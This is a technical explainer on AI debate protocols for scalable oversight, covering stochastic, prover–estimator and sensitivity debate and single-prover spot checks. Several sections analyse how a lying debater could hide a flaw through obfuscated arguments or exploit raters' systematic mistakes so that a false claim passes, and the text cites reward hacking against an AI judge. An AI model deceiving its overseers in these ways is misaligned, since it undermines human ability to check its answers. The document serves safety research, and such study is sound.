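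They illustrate this with a survey of n people. The average answer hardly changes if a few people's answers shift slightly, but the XOR of the answers, which records whether the number of yeses is odd, can flip when one person changes her mind. They argue that computing something like the XOR accurately is almost meaningless when nobody knows the answer probabilities exactly, so excluding it loses little.

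Theorem 6.2 then guarantees that the protocol accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 if Alice defends it honestly, and a false one with probability at most 2/5 if Bob is honest. The honest debater's work is proportional to $K^2T\log T$. The number of questions the verifier asks people is proportional to $K^2$, so it doesn't grow with $T$ unless $K$ does.

A single debate is therefore only modestly better than a coin toss. Taking the majority verdict of about 65 independent debates raises the chance of a correct verdict to roughly 95% (own calculation).

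### How the proof uses its margins

The proof assumes that M itself is right more than two-thirds of the time, and part of the gap between 2/3 and 3/5 allows for the debaters' and raters' sampling errors. All thresholds depend on a number d, which is 150K rounded up. The values below are for K = 1, converted from the general formulas to percentage points.

- An honest Alice states a probability within 1/(8d) of the truth, or 0.08 points.
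- An honest Bob aborts if her figure differs from his own estimate by at least 1/(2d), or 0.33 points.
- After an abort, Alice loses if her figure differs from the raters' share by at least 1/(4d), or 0.17 points.

If Alice is off by 3/(4d) or more, which is half a point, Bob almost certainly aborts and the raters almost certainly confirm that he was right to. If she is off by less, her error may go uncorrected. The debate then proceeds as though M had queried an oracle within 1/d of the real one, and the Lipschitz condition limits the change in M's acceptance probability to K/d, which is at most 1/150.

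A true claim therefore gets through with probability at least

$$\Big(\tfrac23-\tfrac1{150}\Big)\Big(\tfrac{49}{50}\Big)^2\approx 0.634>\tfrac35,$$

where the factors of 49/50 allow for bad luck in sampling. For a false claim, Brown-Cohen and colleagues add up the corresponding terms and get exactly $\frac13+\frac1{150}+\frac1{25}+\frac1{50}=\frac25$.

The proof requires each debater to estimate every probability from $192d^2\log(100T)$ samples of O. For a procedure of a million steps with K = 1, that is about 80 million simulated human answers per step (own calculation). A real model would presumably state a probability directly, but that probability would still have to be within 0.08 percentage points of the correct one at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can predict people, and they leave open whether debaters with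 an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

### Twenty million raters for one question

The printed protocol specifies how many people the verifier has to ask after an abort:

$$r=192\,d^2\log 100.$$

With K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 19.9 million if the logarithm is natural (own calculation), which the proof in the appendix confirms. The proof uses a bound of 1/50 on the chance that the raters' share misses the true probability by 1/(8d). A natural logarithm gives exactly that bound, whereas a base-10 logarithm would give 27%.

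So to decide whether 75% is the right figure for study 212, the verifier would put the same question to about 20 million people. It needs that many to catch a debater who misstates every answer by half a percentage point. Larger lies take far fewer people to detect: about 60 are enough to tell a true probability of 75% from one of 50% with an error rate of 2% (own calculation).

When the judge's answers are random, the number of human judgments the protocol needs is still constant, but it can be large. The caffeine review needs about 400 human judgments if the researcher runs M directly. After an abort, the protocol needs 50,000 times as many, or about 20 million, so with these constants it saves human effort only on procedures with more than 20 million questions. By contrast, the error-free judge in *Debate is efficient with your time* reads 23 bits to settle a computation of a million steps.

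The count is this high partly because the proof is loose. Setting d to 30K and using a sharper standard bound on sampling error (Hoeffding's inequality) reduces it by a factor of 150, to about 130,000, and the protocol would still accept a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 43% of the time (own calculation). Even 130,000 is impractical for a review of 400 studies.

This is less of a problem for two reasons. The verifier asks people only when Bob aborts, which happens in at most 4% of debates if both debaters follow the protocol (own calculation from the proof). Training also doesn't need a reliable verdict on every debate. A developer could ask a single rater and reward the debater whose stated probability had the smaller squared error against her answer (own suggestion). On average that rewards the better prediction, and the noise would cancel out over many debates.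 The theorem doesn't cover this version, though.

The constants are also not final. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* describes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. That version uses different constants, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust if in doubt. It replaces the joint coin toss with an outside source of randomness and counts only oracle queries toward running time. The figure of 20 million therefore applies to the printed protocol. A machine-checked proof rules out mistakes in the derivation, but it can't show that people resemble the oracle. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the paper "just a baby step".

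### How much bias the theorem tolerates

The Lipschitz condition was meant for small estimation errors, but it can also give a limit on how biased people may be. Let O* be the answers that unbiased judges would give, and suppose that real people's probability of saying yes differs from theirs by at most δ on every question. If M would accept a true claim with probability above 2/3 when it consults O*, it accepts with probability above 2/3 − Kδ when it consults real people. For a false claim, the acceptance probability stays below 1/3 + Kδ. The majority verdict over many runs of M is therefore right as long as

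$$K\delta\le\tfrac16.$$

The debate protocol adds its own inaccuracies. Its bound for false claims rises from 2/5 to 2/5 + Kδ, so taking the majority result of many debates is safe if Kδ is below 1/10 (own derivation).

The table applies the more generous limit of 1/6 to four ways of using people's answers to 401 questions (own calculation). The caffeine review had 400 questions, and the extra one prevents a tied vote. The last column gives the number of raters that the printed protocol would need after an abort.

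| How M reaches its verdict | K | Largest tolerated bias | Raters after an abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the answer to one question chosen at random | 1 | 17 points | 20 million |
| Majority of answers, 90% of raters say yes to each question | 2.2 | 8 points | 95 million |
| Majority of answers, about 51% say yes to each question | 16 | 1 point | 5 billion |
| Odd or even number of yeses, raters almost unanimous | 401 | 0.04 points | 3 trillion |

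When K is close to T, as in the bottom row, the tolerated bias is about 1/(6T). No survey could establish that people are that close to unbiased. The limit in the second row is stricter than necessary, since raters could lean 40 points towards no before the majority changed. The third row has no such margin, and it describes the case where a person would most want help, when opinion on the evidence is almost evenly split.

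The limit is also strict because δ is the *largest* error on any question. If methodologists would call a study with a one-third dropout rate flawed 95% of the time, and ordinary raters would do so 30% of the time, the raters' bias on that question is 65 percentage points. This exceeds every limit in the table, even if the raters are perfect on the other 400 questions and the verdict barely depends on this one. The Lipschitz condition doesn't distinguish between a judge who is badly wrong on one question and one who is badly wrong on all of them. It suits a small bias spread over many questions, but mistaken beliefs tend to produce large errors on a few.

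### Winning by predicting the raters

Beyond those limits, the theorem still holds, but it guarantees an answer that matches the raters' judgments, even when those judgments are wrong. For the study with the high dropout rate, the theorem counts 30% as correct because 30% of raters say yes. If Alice knows that the study is flawed and says 95%, Bob can abort, the verifier finds that only 30% of raters say yes, and she loses. A debater who shares the raters' mistake, or who knows better and conceals it, can say 30% and pass the same check.

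More raters would make this worse for her. With ten raters, chance might occasionally help her, but 20 million would let the verifier measure their shared mistake to within a tenth of a point and enforce it.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives an example where this could matter a great deal. Robert Moses never held elected office, but he drafted laws for New York State that gave him enormous power through a few key phrases, which the legislators who passed them didn't notice. The hope is that an AI system drafting a law would face an opponent as skilled as Moses, who would point out such a phrase. But in the stochastic protocol, the opponent can win only if the drafter has mispredicted the raters. If nine out of ten lawyers would see nothing wrong with the phrase, the drafter reports this, and the opponent has nothing to object to (own analysis).

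The designer could write M so that raters see an explanation of the phrase before they answer. This might well change the nine lawyers' answers. But if a debater supplies the explanation, the raters' answers also depend on how persuasive it is, and the designer has to hope that true explanations persuade people more than false ones.

The model produces the same O whether raters split because of honest disagreement or because of ignorance. If 30% of raters call a study flawed, the case may be borderline, or those 30% may know some statistics while the rest are guessing. In the second case, the designer should find better raters or ask a different question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention separating these two kinds of uncertainty as a possible direction for later work.

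### When Alice also proposes the plan

If the researcher has no plan for the review, she could ask the AI system to devise one, justify it step by step and then carry it out. Another theorem in the same paper covers this case, with the same guarantees of 3/5 and 2/5. Alice produces the plan and its justification, which together form a *witness*. M asks people whether each step of the justification is clearly correct, and then executes the plan. The debate proceeds as before.

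The definition of a false claim is now much stricter: M must reject *every* plan that Alice could propose for the claim, each with probability above 2/3. If even one bad plan would win the raters' approval and lead to a yes, then yes is not a wrong answer under the theorem. Protection against persuasion therefore depends entirely on the assumption that M rejects every such plan.

Bob, the opponent, can't help here, because he may dispute how M would rule on Alice's plan but can't offer a better plan of his own. Suppose there is one chance in a million that the raters would approve a given wrong plan. If Alice can choose among a million wrong plans, and the chances are independent, the probability that the raters would approve at least one is 63%. With ten million, it's practically certain (own calculation). This problem is familiar in research even without AI, since someone who tries enough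 defensible ways of analysing the same data will often find one that gives the result she wants.

The theorem also covers only arguments that a person could in principle check by reading every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may reach an answer by shortcuts that people can't judge, and that a version in steps they can judge may be far too long even for the system to write down. If a shortcut takes a million steps and the human version takes the square of that, Alice would have to produce a trillion steps (own example). The debaters could instead debate one branch of the long version at a time, but in such recursive debates an argument can contain an error that neither debater is able to locate.

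### The question left open

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their random oracle only "partially addresses" human fallibility, and they ask whether the results extend to "settings where O gives incorrect answers on some subset of queries". They distinguish errors on randomly selected questions from errors that may fall on any questions, as long as there aren't too many. Their conference slides list a related topic for future work, that debaters may exploit questions that human judges systematically get wrong.

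The version with arbitrary errors is harder, and more realistic if debaters choose what to argue about. Errors scattered at random over 1% of the studies might do the caffeine review little harm, but the same 1% could decide the result if a debater can influence which studies or flaws come up. Any answer therefore depends on M as well as the judge, specifically on how many wrong answers M can tolerate and whether anyone can steer M towards them. Irving later proposed a debate protocol for a judge who is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, when nobody knows which ones. Chen and colleagues instead design protocols with a single prover, rather than two debaters, for computations that consult human judgment.

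## Arguments built from many uncertain sub-claims

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out her whole argument. When the argument is too long for that, the debaters can use recursive debate instead. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, the debaters pick one, Alice splits that one, and so on until they reach a *leaf*, a question small enough for the judge to answer. The debaters produce only one path through the argument, but one of them has to choose the right path, and sometimes neither knows which it is.

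### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported on debates they had run between people about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. Researchers now call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. A computer can quickly establish that the number isn't prime, using a test that reveals nothing about its factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither range contains one. Both debaters have run the test, so both know that one of her two statements is false. If Bob could say which one, and keep doing so as she divided the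 ranges further, he would have factored RSA-2048. He can only guess, and his chance of reaching the smaller factor is about one in $10^{308}$ (own calculation), so Alice is telling the truth at practically every leaf he reaches.

In the prime-counting debate of 2018, Bob could always say which half-count was wrong, but only because the theorem gave him unlimited computing power.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this lie to work in practice, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor therefore proves little. Arguments in ordinary language worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could build a hard-to-expose false argument for every physics question they were studying. To build one, the liar picks a related sub-claim that would probably be true if her false answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true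 otherwise. She asserts the sub-claim, asserts that it supports her answer, and then defends both assertions in the same way.

A version in formal logic shows why this works. To defend a false statement F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is wrong, the second if A is true and the first if A is false, and nobody can say which without knowing whether A is true. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaf claims and exactly one is false (own calculation), so an honest expert can say only that each has about a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

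A judge can't reject every argument built from many uncertain sub-claims, because an honest argument may also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest critic can also claim to be sure that there is a mistake somewhere. In two partly worked-out honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano published, the largest disagreement at a leaf was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

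Buhl and colleagues regard obfuscated arguments as the main way a debate could fail to reproduce the full procedure M. Writing out the whole argument would expose the false step, but doing so isn't feasible.

### Prover–estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), Alice, the *prover*, splits claims into sub-claims and chooses which one to discuss next. Bob, the *estimator*, only states how likely each one is to be true and no longer has to find the mistake. Alice earns a reward by showing that one of his probabilities is wrong, and she has to say in advance whether it is too high or too low. She can't do this reliably if she can't locate the flaw in her own argument.

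The debate has d levels, and Alice splits each claim into q sub-claims. A parameter ρ, explained below, sets the size of the rewards. What Alice gains, Bob loses. In the revised version of July 2026, the debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. Alice receives $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ if it matches her answer.
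2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim.
3. Bob states a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A random draw from Bob's distribution picks one combination, and a rule that everybody accepted beforehand works out whether the current claim would then be true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
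5. Alice picks one sub-claim. Bob's overall probability for it carries over, and the debaters return to step 2.
6. At a leaf, the human judge rules true or false. Alice gains or loses the difference between the ruling and Bob's last probability.

A reward in step 4 has weight $\rho^{-k}$ when $k$ levels remain, so each round has $\rho$ times the weight of the one before, and the judge's ruling has weight 1.

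Suppose Alice uses this protocol to argue that RSA-2048 is prime (my own example). She splits the possible factors into ten ranges and states, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob has run a primality test, so he gives her overall claim a probability of 0%. He says that exactly one range contains the smaller factor and that all ten are equally likely, so he gives each of her statements 90%. Every draw from his distribution makes one statement false, which agrees with his 0%. Alice can pick a range and object that 90% is too low, but she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so her average gain is zero.

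Bob needs to give probabilities for combinations of statements because his individual probabilities don't determine how likely all ten are to be true together. If the statements were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, all ten would be true about 35% of the time, but Bob puts that probability at 0%.

The size of the rewards also matters. Barnes and Christiano noticed that if a claim's honest probability is 98%, a debater who says 99.99% will look better 98% of the time. A reward that depends only on who wins therefore trains debaters to be overconfident. Here, Alice could call 99.99% too high and gain about two points on average (own calculation).

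### How much do small doubts matter?

Bob might also misuse his probabilities by casting a little doubt on everything an honest Alice says. How much this hurts her depends on the structure of her argument. Let z be the correct answers to the sub-claims, and let z′ be answers drawn from any distribution that gets each individual sub-claim wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε and every such distribution,

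$$P\big[\text{verdict from } z' \neq \text{verdict from } z\big]\le\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the caffeine report's conclusion holds if most of the studies support it, and two thirds do. To overturn the majority, Bob has to make a sixth of all the studies fail, which is a quarter of those in favour. If he picks that quarter at random, each supporting study fails with probability 1/4 and the verdict changes every time, so ρ is 4.

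If the conclusion requires all n sub-claims to be true, Bob can pick one at random and make it false. Each sub-claim fails with probability only 1/n, but the verdict always changes, so ρ is n. A 99-step proof therefore has a ρ of 99, and a single mistake in it is very easy to hide.

The main theorem in the June 2025 version was wrong because of how it defined stability. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarises that version, in which Bob estimated *conditional* probabilities, so his estimate for each sub-claim could depend on whether the earlier ones were true. The corrected version uses *marginal* probabilities, the overall chance that each sub-claim is true.

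The choice can matter a lot, as the following case shows (own example). Alice makes three true sub-claims, and the verdict depends on whether most of them are true. Bob says that the first is false with a probability of 10%, and that if it is false, so are the other two. If the first is true, he is exactly right about the others. His large errors apply only if the first is false, which he calls unlikely, so Alice would seldom get to challenge them. Yet he gives the false verdict a probability of 10%, whereas three independent doubts of 10% would give it only 2.8%. The error does show up in his marginal probabilities for the three sub-claims, which are all 10 points too low.

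The correction mattered beyond the paper itself, because Buhl and colleagues had put their hopes in this protocol while it was still unpublished.

### What the corrected theorem promises

Completeness requires that Alice can correctly answer every sub-claim that comes up and that her argument is ρ-stable at every step. If so, her expected payoff is at least $\rho^{-(d+1)}$, whatever Bob does. She names the correct direction each time and always picks the sub-claim on which Bob is furthest from the truth. Let $e_k$ be his error on the claim under discussion when k levels remain. Compared with honesty, lying gains Bob at most

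$$\rho^{-(d+1)}e_d+\sum_{k=1}^{d}\rho^{-k}\big(\rho\,e_{k-1}-e_k\big)-e_0=-\big(\rho^{-d}-\rho^{-(d+1)}\big)\,e_d.$$

The first term is what Bob saves in the opening draw, the sum is what he gains between rounds, and $e_0$ is what he loses when the judge rules. Almost all of this cancels, and the remainder is never positive. The cancellation shows why the rewards have to grow by a factor of ρ in each round. An error may shrink by that factor each time Bob spreads it over the sub-claims.

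Soundness covers the case where Alice lies. For every strategy she might use, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice answers correctly})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. He never has to find the flaw. The proof starts with a Bob who is completely unsure and looks for any test, built from Alice's own abilities, that can tell his probabilities from the truth. Each time it finds one, it adjusts his probabilities to defeat that test. A limited number of adjustments is enough. Nobody could carry out this construction, because it needs the true answers, but it proves that a suitable Bob exists. A developer would have to hope that training finds one.

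The size Bob needs grows in proportion to $q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2$, where n is the length of the question. Suppose there are five levels of seven sub-claims, decided by majorities of four to three (so ρ is 4), and Alice must be right on at least 95% of questions. The formula then gives about $6\times10^{19}$ steps for each bit of the question, before any constant factor (own calculation). This is an upper bound, and a trained network might do as well with far fewer steps. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, raised the possibility that these Bobs are still too inefficient to matter in practice.

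The 95% figure also depends on Alice's arguments meeting the conditions for completeness on all but about one question in 410,000 (own calculation). The theorem is this strict because an honest debater's average payoff is only 1/4,096, and a single bad debate can reduce her payoff by a thousand times that amount.

The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, and only if Bob can adapt to Alice. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits and the other responds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

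### Why unstable arguments go to waste

The soundness proof does not use stability. If Alice gives a fragile argument with a hidden flaw, Bob can spread his doubts over its parts, as he did with RSA-2048, so she gains nothing. Bob can also use this tactic against an honest Alice whose argument is fragile.

Suppose the debate has a single level, the rewards are set for ρ = 4, and Alice truthfully claims that all of 99 sub-claims hold (own example). If both sides played honestly, she would earn 1/16. Bob instead says that her conclusion is certainly false because exactly one sub-claim is false, but he doesn't know which, so he gives each a 98/99 probability of being true. Alice picks any of them, the judge confirms it, and she earns 1/99, about a sixth of what she should get. If she had instead relied on 66 supporting studies out of 99 and a majority rule, Bob would have had to give those 66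 an average probability of at least 17/66 of being wrong to stay consistent, and she would have earned 0.26.

The protocol therefore fails to reward some correct answers but doesn't reward false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the developer can notice this failure, because Alice's average payoff stays below the known threshold.

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics, but she writes in her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in *Debate update*. She had always seen the difficulty as one of completeness, since anyone can avoid accepting false arguments by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated. She wants a way to accept honest arguments that look the same as obfuscated ones. A long proof that a primality test works is as fragile as the lie about factors, but mathematicians have concepts that would help them quickly find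 a wrong lemma if there were one. A protocol that could tell whether the debaters have such concepts would let the judge trust more arguments. Irving agreed with her.

Her objection is strongest for mathematics and for plans in which every step has to work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that debaters could hand mathematical sub-claims to a proof-checking program and save debate for questions that rest on much uncertain evidence. On those questions, Alice can make a fragile argument more robust by supporting each claim with several pieces of evidence and going with the majority. John von Neumann devised this method for building reliable machines out of unreliable parts.

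That method only works if the evidence is independent. If it isn't, the protocol could be unsafe as well as less useful. Ten caffeine studies that all use the same badly designed memory test amount to one piece of evidence. The protocol would not reveal the shared flaw, so somebody has to establish independence by other means. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could even tell that three pieces of evidence are independent.

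### Letting chance choose the sub-claim

In 2026, Li and colleagues presented a simpler protocol for the same kinds of argument. It uses *fractional block sensitivity*, a measure from the theory of how many questions an algorithm must ask. For a given set of answers to the sub-claims, call a group of them *sensitive* if changing all the answers in the group would change the verdict. Give each sub-claim i a weight $t_i\ge 0$ such that every sensitive group weighs at least 1 in total. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight:

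$$\min\sum_i t_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge1\ \text{ for every sensitive group } B.$$

This number equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is ρ-stable. If 66 of 99 studies support the caffeine report, 17 of them have to fail before the majority changes. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is therefore enough, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9.

In each round, Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and states whether each is true. Bob computes the sensitivity, and if it is above the agreed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. At a leaf, Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer.

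The proof is short. If Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, some of her answers to the sub-claims must be wrong too, and correcting them would change the verdict. The wrong answers therefore form a sensitive group. That group weighs at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob lands on a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. After d levels, he has followed the lie all the way to a leaf with probability at least

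$$\rho^{-d}.$$

Bob only needs to understand how the verdict depends on the sub-claims, without having any opinion about which of them are false. The table gives the chance of catching a lie over five levels when Alice splits every claim into 99 sub-claims (own calculation).

| Alice's argument at each level | ρ | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, all 99 in favour | 2.0 | 1 in 30 |
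| Majority, 80 in favour | 2.6 | 1 in 114 |
| Majority, 66 in favour | 3.9 | 1 in 882 |
| Majority, 55 in favour | 9.2 | 1 in 65,000 |
| Majority, 50 in favour | 50 | 1 in 310 million |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 1 in 9.5 billion |

The bottom rows describe arguments that Bob would normally reject as too sensitive. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction. When each step requires a fuzzy human judgment, one should distrust an argument that fails if any single judgment changes.

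Alice's lie about RSA-2048 fails here for a different reason than before (own analysis). With a limit of ρ = 4, she can split the possible factors into at most four ranges at a time, because every range has to be free of factors. After five splits, each range still contains about $10^{305}$ numbers, so no judge could rule on it. Using more ranges per split would make each range smaller, but the splits would then be too sensitive.

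Both protocols reward the same kinds of argument, but the newer one gives stronger guarantees.

| | Prover–estimator debate | Sensitivity debate |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Give probabilities for all combinations | Compute weights and pick at random |
| Who chooses the next sub-claim | Alice | Bob |
| Where the guarantee holds | On average over questions | On every question |
| When honesty is the best strategy | If Bob adapts to Alice | Whatever the opponent does |
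| Difference between honesty and lying | Payoff of $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ | Chance of losing of at least $\rho^{-d}$ |

The fourth row matters for training because each debater can learn a *dominant* strategy, one that is best whatever the opponent does, without waiting for the other to improve. Li and colleagues expect this kind of training to be much more stable than training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium.

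### A limit on every protocol of this kind

With ρ = 4 and five levels, one run exposes a liar with probability at least 1 in 1,024, and about 4,700 runs raise this to 99% (own calculation). That is a lot of debate for one answer, but far less work than reading all 9.5 billion leaves of an argument that splits every claim 99 ways.

Li and colleagues prove that no cleverer protocol can do much better as long as it treats the judge as a black box. They combine Bob and the judge into a single checker who can see the whole argument, talk to Alice and ask for the human answer to any m questions of its choice. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and no two leaves ask the same question, a checker who is right with probability 1 − ε needs

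$$m\ge(1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^{d}$$

questions. For 95% reliability in the example, that is about 922 (own calculation).

The proof considers which leaves the checker tends to ask about. There is always some sensitive group of leaves that it examines with probability at most $m/\rho^d$. A second judge could give the opposite answers on exactly that group and agree with the first judge everywhere else. This would reverse the correct verdict, but the checker would usually get the same answers from both judges.

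This second judge could be any function at all, but human judgments follow patterns, so the limit might not apply to people. Someone who has seen how a rater treats high dropout rates in twenty studies can guess what she will say about the next one. Li and colleagues suggest that progress will require some assumption of this sort, though they doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment as the strongest results on interactive proofs require. A protocol that used such patterns could need fewer questions, but a liar could learn the patterns too.

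### When one leaf in a thousand is wrong

Both results assume that the judge rules correctly at the leaves, in that they define the correct answer to a leaf as whatever the judge says. The numbers above suggest how accurate the judge would need to be.

In the sensitivity debate with ρ = 4 and d = 5, if the judge rules wrongly 0.1% of the time, an honest Alice loses 0.10% of her debates. An Alice who lies no more than she must loses about 0.20% (own calculation). Both win almost every debate, and the difference between their loss rates is about as large as the judge's error rate.

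Repeating the debate makes things worse if a single loss counts as proof of lying. It takes about 4,700 runs to have a 99% chance of catching a liar, and over that many runs an honest Alice would also have about a 99% chance of losing at least once (own calculation).

Errors are easy to reduce if they are independent each time the judge rules on the same leaf. Deciding each leaf by a majority of three rulings reduces the error rate from 0.1% to 0.0003%, and the honest Alice then gets through all the runs with a probability of 98.6% (own calculation). This takes 14,000 human rulings instead of 4,700.

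Asking the judge again doesn't remove fixed errors, and even rare ones can let a liar win. When two thirds of the sub-claims at each level are supposed to be true, a liar needs only a quarter of those to be false, then a quarter of the ones beneath each false one, and so on. At the bottom, only one in 1,024 of the leaves she presents as true has to be false (own calculation). If she can arrange for all of those false leaves to be questions the judge gets wrong, the judge will approve the false conclusion every time, even while being right about 99.9% of the leaves.

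Bob's random choices prevent Alice from steering the sensitivity debate once she has split a claim, but she still decides how to split it. If the rater doesn't see a high dropout rate as a problem, Alice can support a false conclusion with studies in which half the participants dropped out.

Prover–estimator debate gives Alice more control, because she also chooses which sub-claim to discuss. The judge's ruling is worth up to 1, while an honest Alice earns a total of 1/4,096 per debate. Suppose Bob knows that dropouts ruined a study and gives "this study is sound" a probability of 0%. If Alice says that this is too low and the judge wrongly rules that the study is sound, she earns the full 1. If this happens in one debate out of 4,096, her average payoff matches an honest prover's (own calculation), so a developer who uses that payoff to check whether training has worked would see no sign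 of a problem.

Even when the judge's errors are random and independent, Alice can exploit Bob if he is overconfident. If the judge errs 0.1% of the time, Alice can earn about four times the honest payoff by betting against every probability of 0% or 100% that Bob states. Bob can prevent this by stating 0.1% and 99.9% instead (own analysis).

Training does find errors of this kind. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that when Google DeepMind researchers trained a single model directly on an AI judge's scores for mathematics problems, the scores kept rising while the true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced the problem, but those debates used neither of the protocols described here, so they don't show what happens when the honest signal is as small as 1/4,096.

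*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the only training experiment so far on prover–estimator debate. Small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, debated reading-comprehension questions, and commercial models ruled at the leaves by majority vote. Training barely changed the prover, and the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness.

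Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and how language models learn, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. The limitations they list make this hard to accept. The models were tiny by current standards, the debates were shallow, and no argument contained a deliberately hidden flaw. They also trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities, not to minimise Alice's payoff. The experiment provides little evidence about obfuscation, but it is consistent with the worry that a small reward for honesty disappears when rulings at the leaves are unreliable.

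### Mistakes that both debaters can predict

Alice's profit from the dropout study depended on Bob giving the true probability that the study was sound. If Bob has also learned how the rater rules, he can instead say that the rater will almost certainly call the study sound, and Alice earns nothing from the leaf. But Bob's other probabilities have to be consistent with this one, so he treats a ruined study as sound throughout the debate. The protocol then returns the conclusion that follows from the rater's mistake, which is the result the theorem guarantees.

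The sensitivity debate reproduces the rater's mistake as well, because an Alice who reports that the study is unsound loses at the leaf.

Sometimes Bob has no good answer. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people rated positive-sounding claims as probable and negative-sounding ones as improbable. He suspected Bob would lose, because people's answers might be inconsistent, so Alice could catch Bob either disagreeing with the judge or contradicting himself.

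He is right about this protocol (own analysis). Suppose the rater says that a high dropout rate does no harm, but also that the students who finished the study were not typical of those who started it. Alice can split "study 212 is reliable" so that it leads to either question, and Bob has to state a probability before he knows which split she will choose. If he says 50%, she names whichever direction she likes, picks the split that goes with it, and collects half of that round's reward. With ρ = 4, half of the first round's reward is twice what an honest prover earns in the whole debate. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that every acceptable split leads to the same answer.

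Irving replied that systematic bias can make M itself unsafe, before the protocol plays any part. He thought a protocol might partly compensate by being robust to certain kinds of systematic error. He singled out automated safety research, which many organisations plan to supervise with methods like these. He wrote that the people who judge this research "love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

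## Computations that survive some wrong answers

One way to handle a biased judge is to design the procedure M so that a few wrong human answers don't change its result. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues use this property instead to remove the need for a second debater. They point out that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful, which developers may not be able to arrange. In their protocols, a verifier questions a single prover and asks people only a few questions.

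### Finding a lie without an opponent

Suppose raters answer yes or no about each of 400 studies, and M computes whether the number of yes answers is odd (own example). Alice, the prover, can reverse the result by misreporting one answer. In a debate, her opponent Bob would point to the misreported answer. A verifier working alone who checks 20 answers at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that no short proof system can cover every computation that consults a random oracle, even if the verifier can question the prover and the prover has limited computing power. A random oracle gives an unpredictable answer to each new question but repeats its answer if asked the same question again. Chen and colleagues explain that, intuitively, if the output depends on every answer being correct, the verifier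 has to check them all and so saves no work.

They avoid the obstacle by restricting M. If M asks ℓ questions, it is *ε-robust* when, on every problem x, its output stays the same even if someone changes up to εℓ of the oracle's answers. If later questions depend on earlier answers, a changed answer may lead M to ask different questions. The oracle answers these truthfully, and only deliberately altered answers count towards the limit. Fractional block sensitivity, by contrast, measures how fragile a single step of an argument is.

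The requirement "on every problem" is hard to meet. A majority vote tolerates many changed answers when two thirds agree, but when the vote is nearly tied, one changed answer is enough to flip the result. The designer can avoid this by making Alice prove that at least two thirds of the answers are yes. If fewer than half are yes, she has to falsify more than a sixth of all the answers, and the verifier can catch that. The verifier gets no guarantee when the true share of yes answers is between a half and two thirds (own analysis).

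### Spot checks

Of the three versions for robust computations, the one that needs the fewest human answers assumes that a liar cannot break standard cryptography. It has four steps:

1. Alice runs M, lists every question with its answer, and sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list. She can later reveal single entries, but she can't alter them without spoiling the fingerprint.
2. She proves that she knows a list that matches the fingerprint and makes M accept. A protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992 lets her do this without sending the list.
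3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, Alice reveals them, and he puts those questions to people.
4. He accepts if every answer matches.

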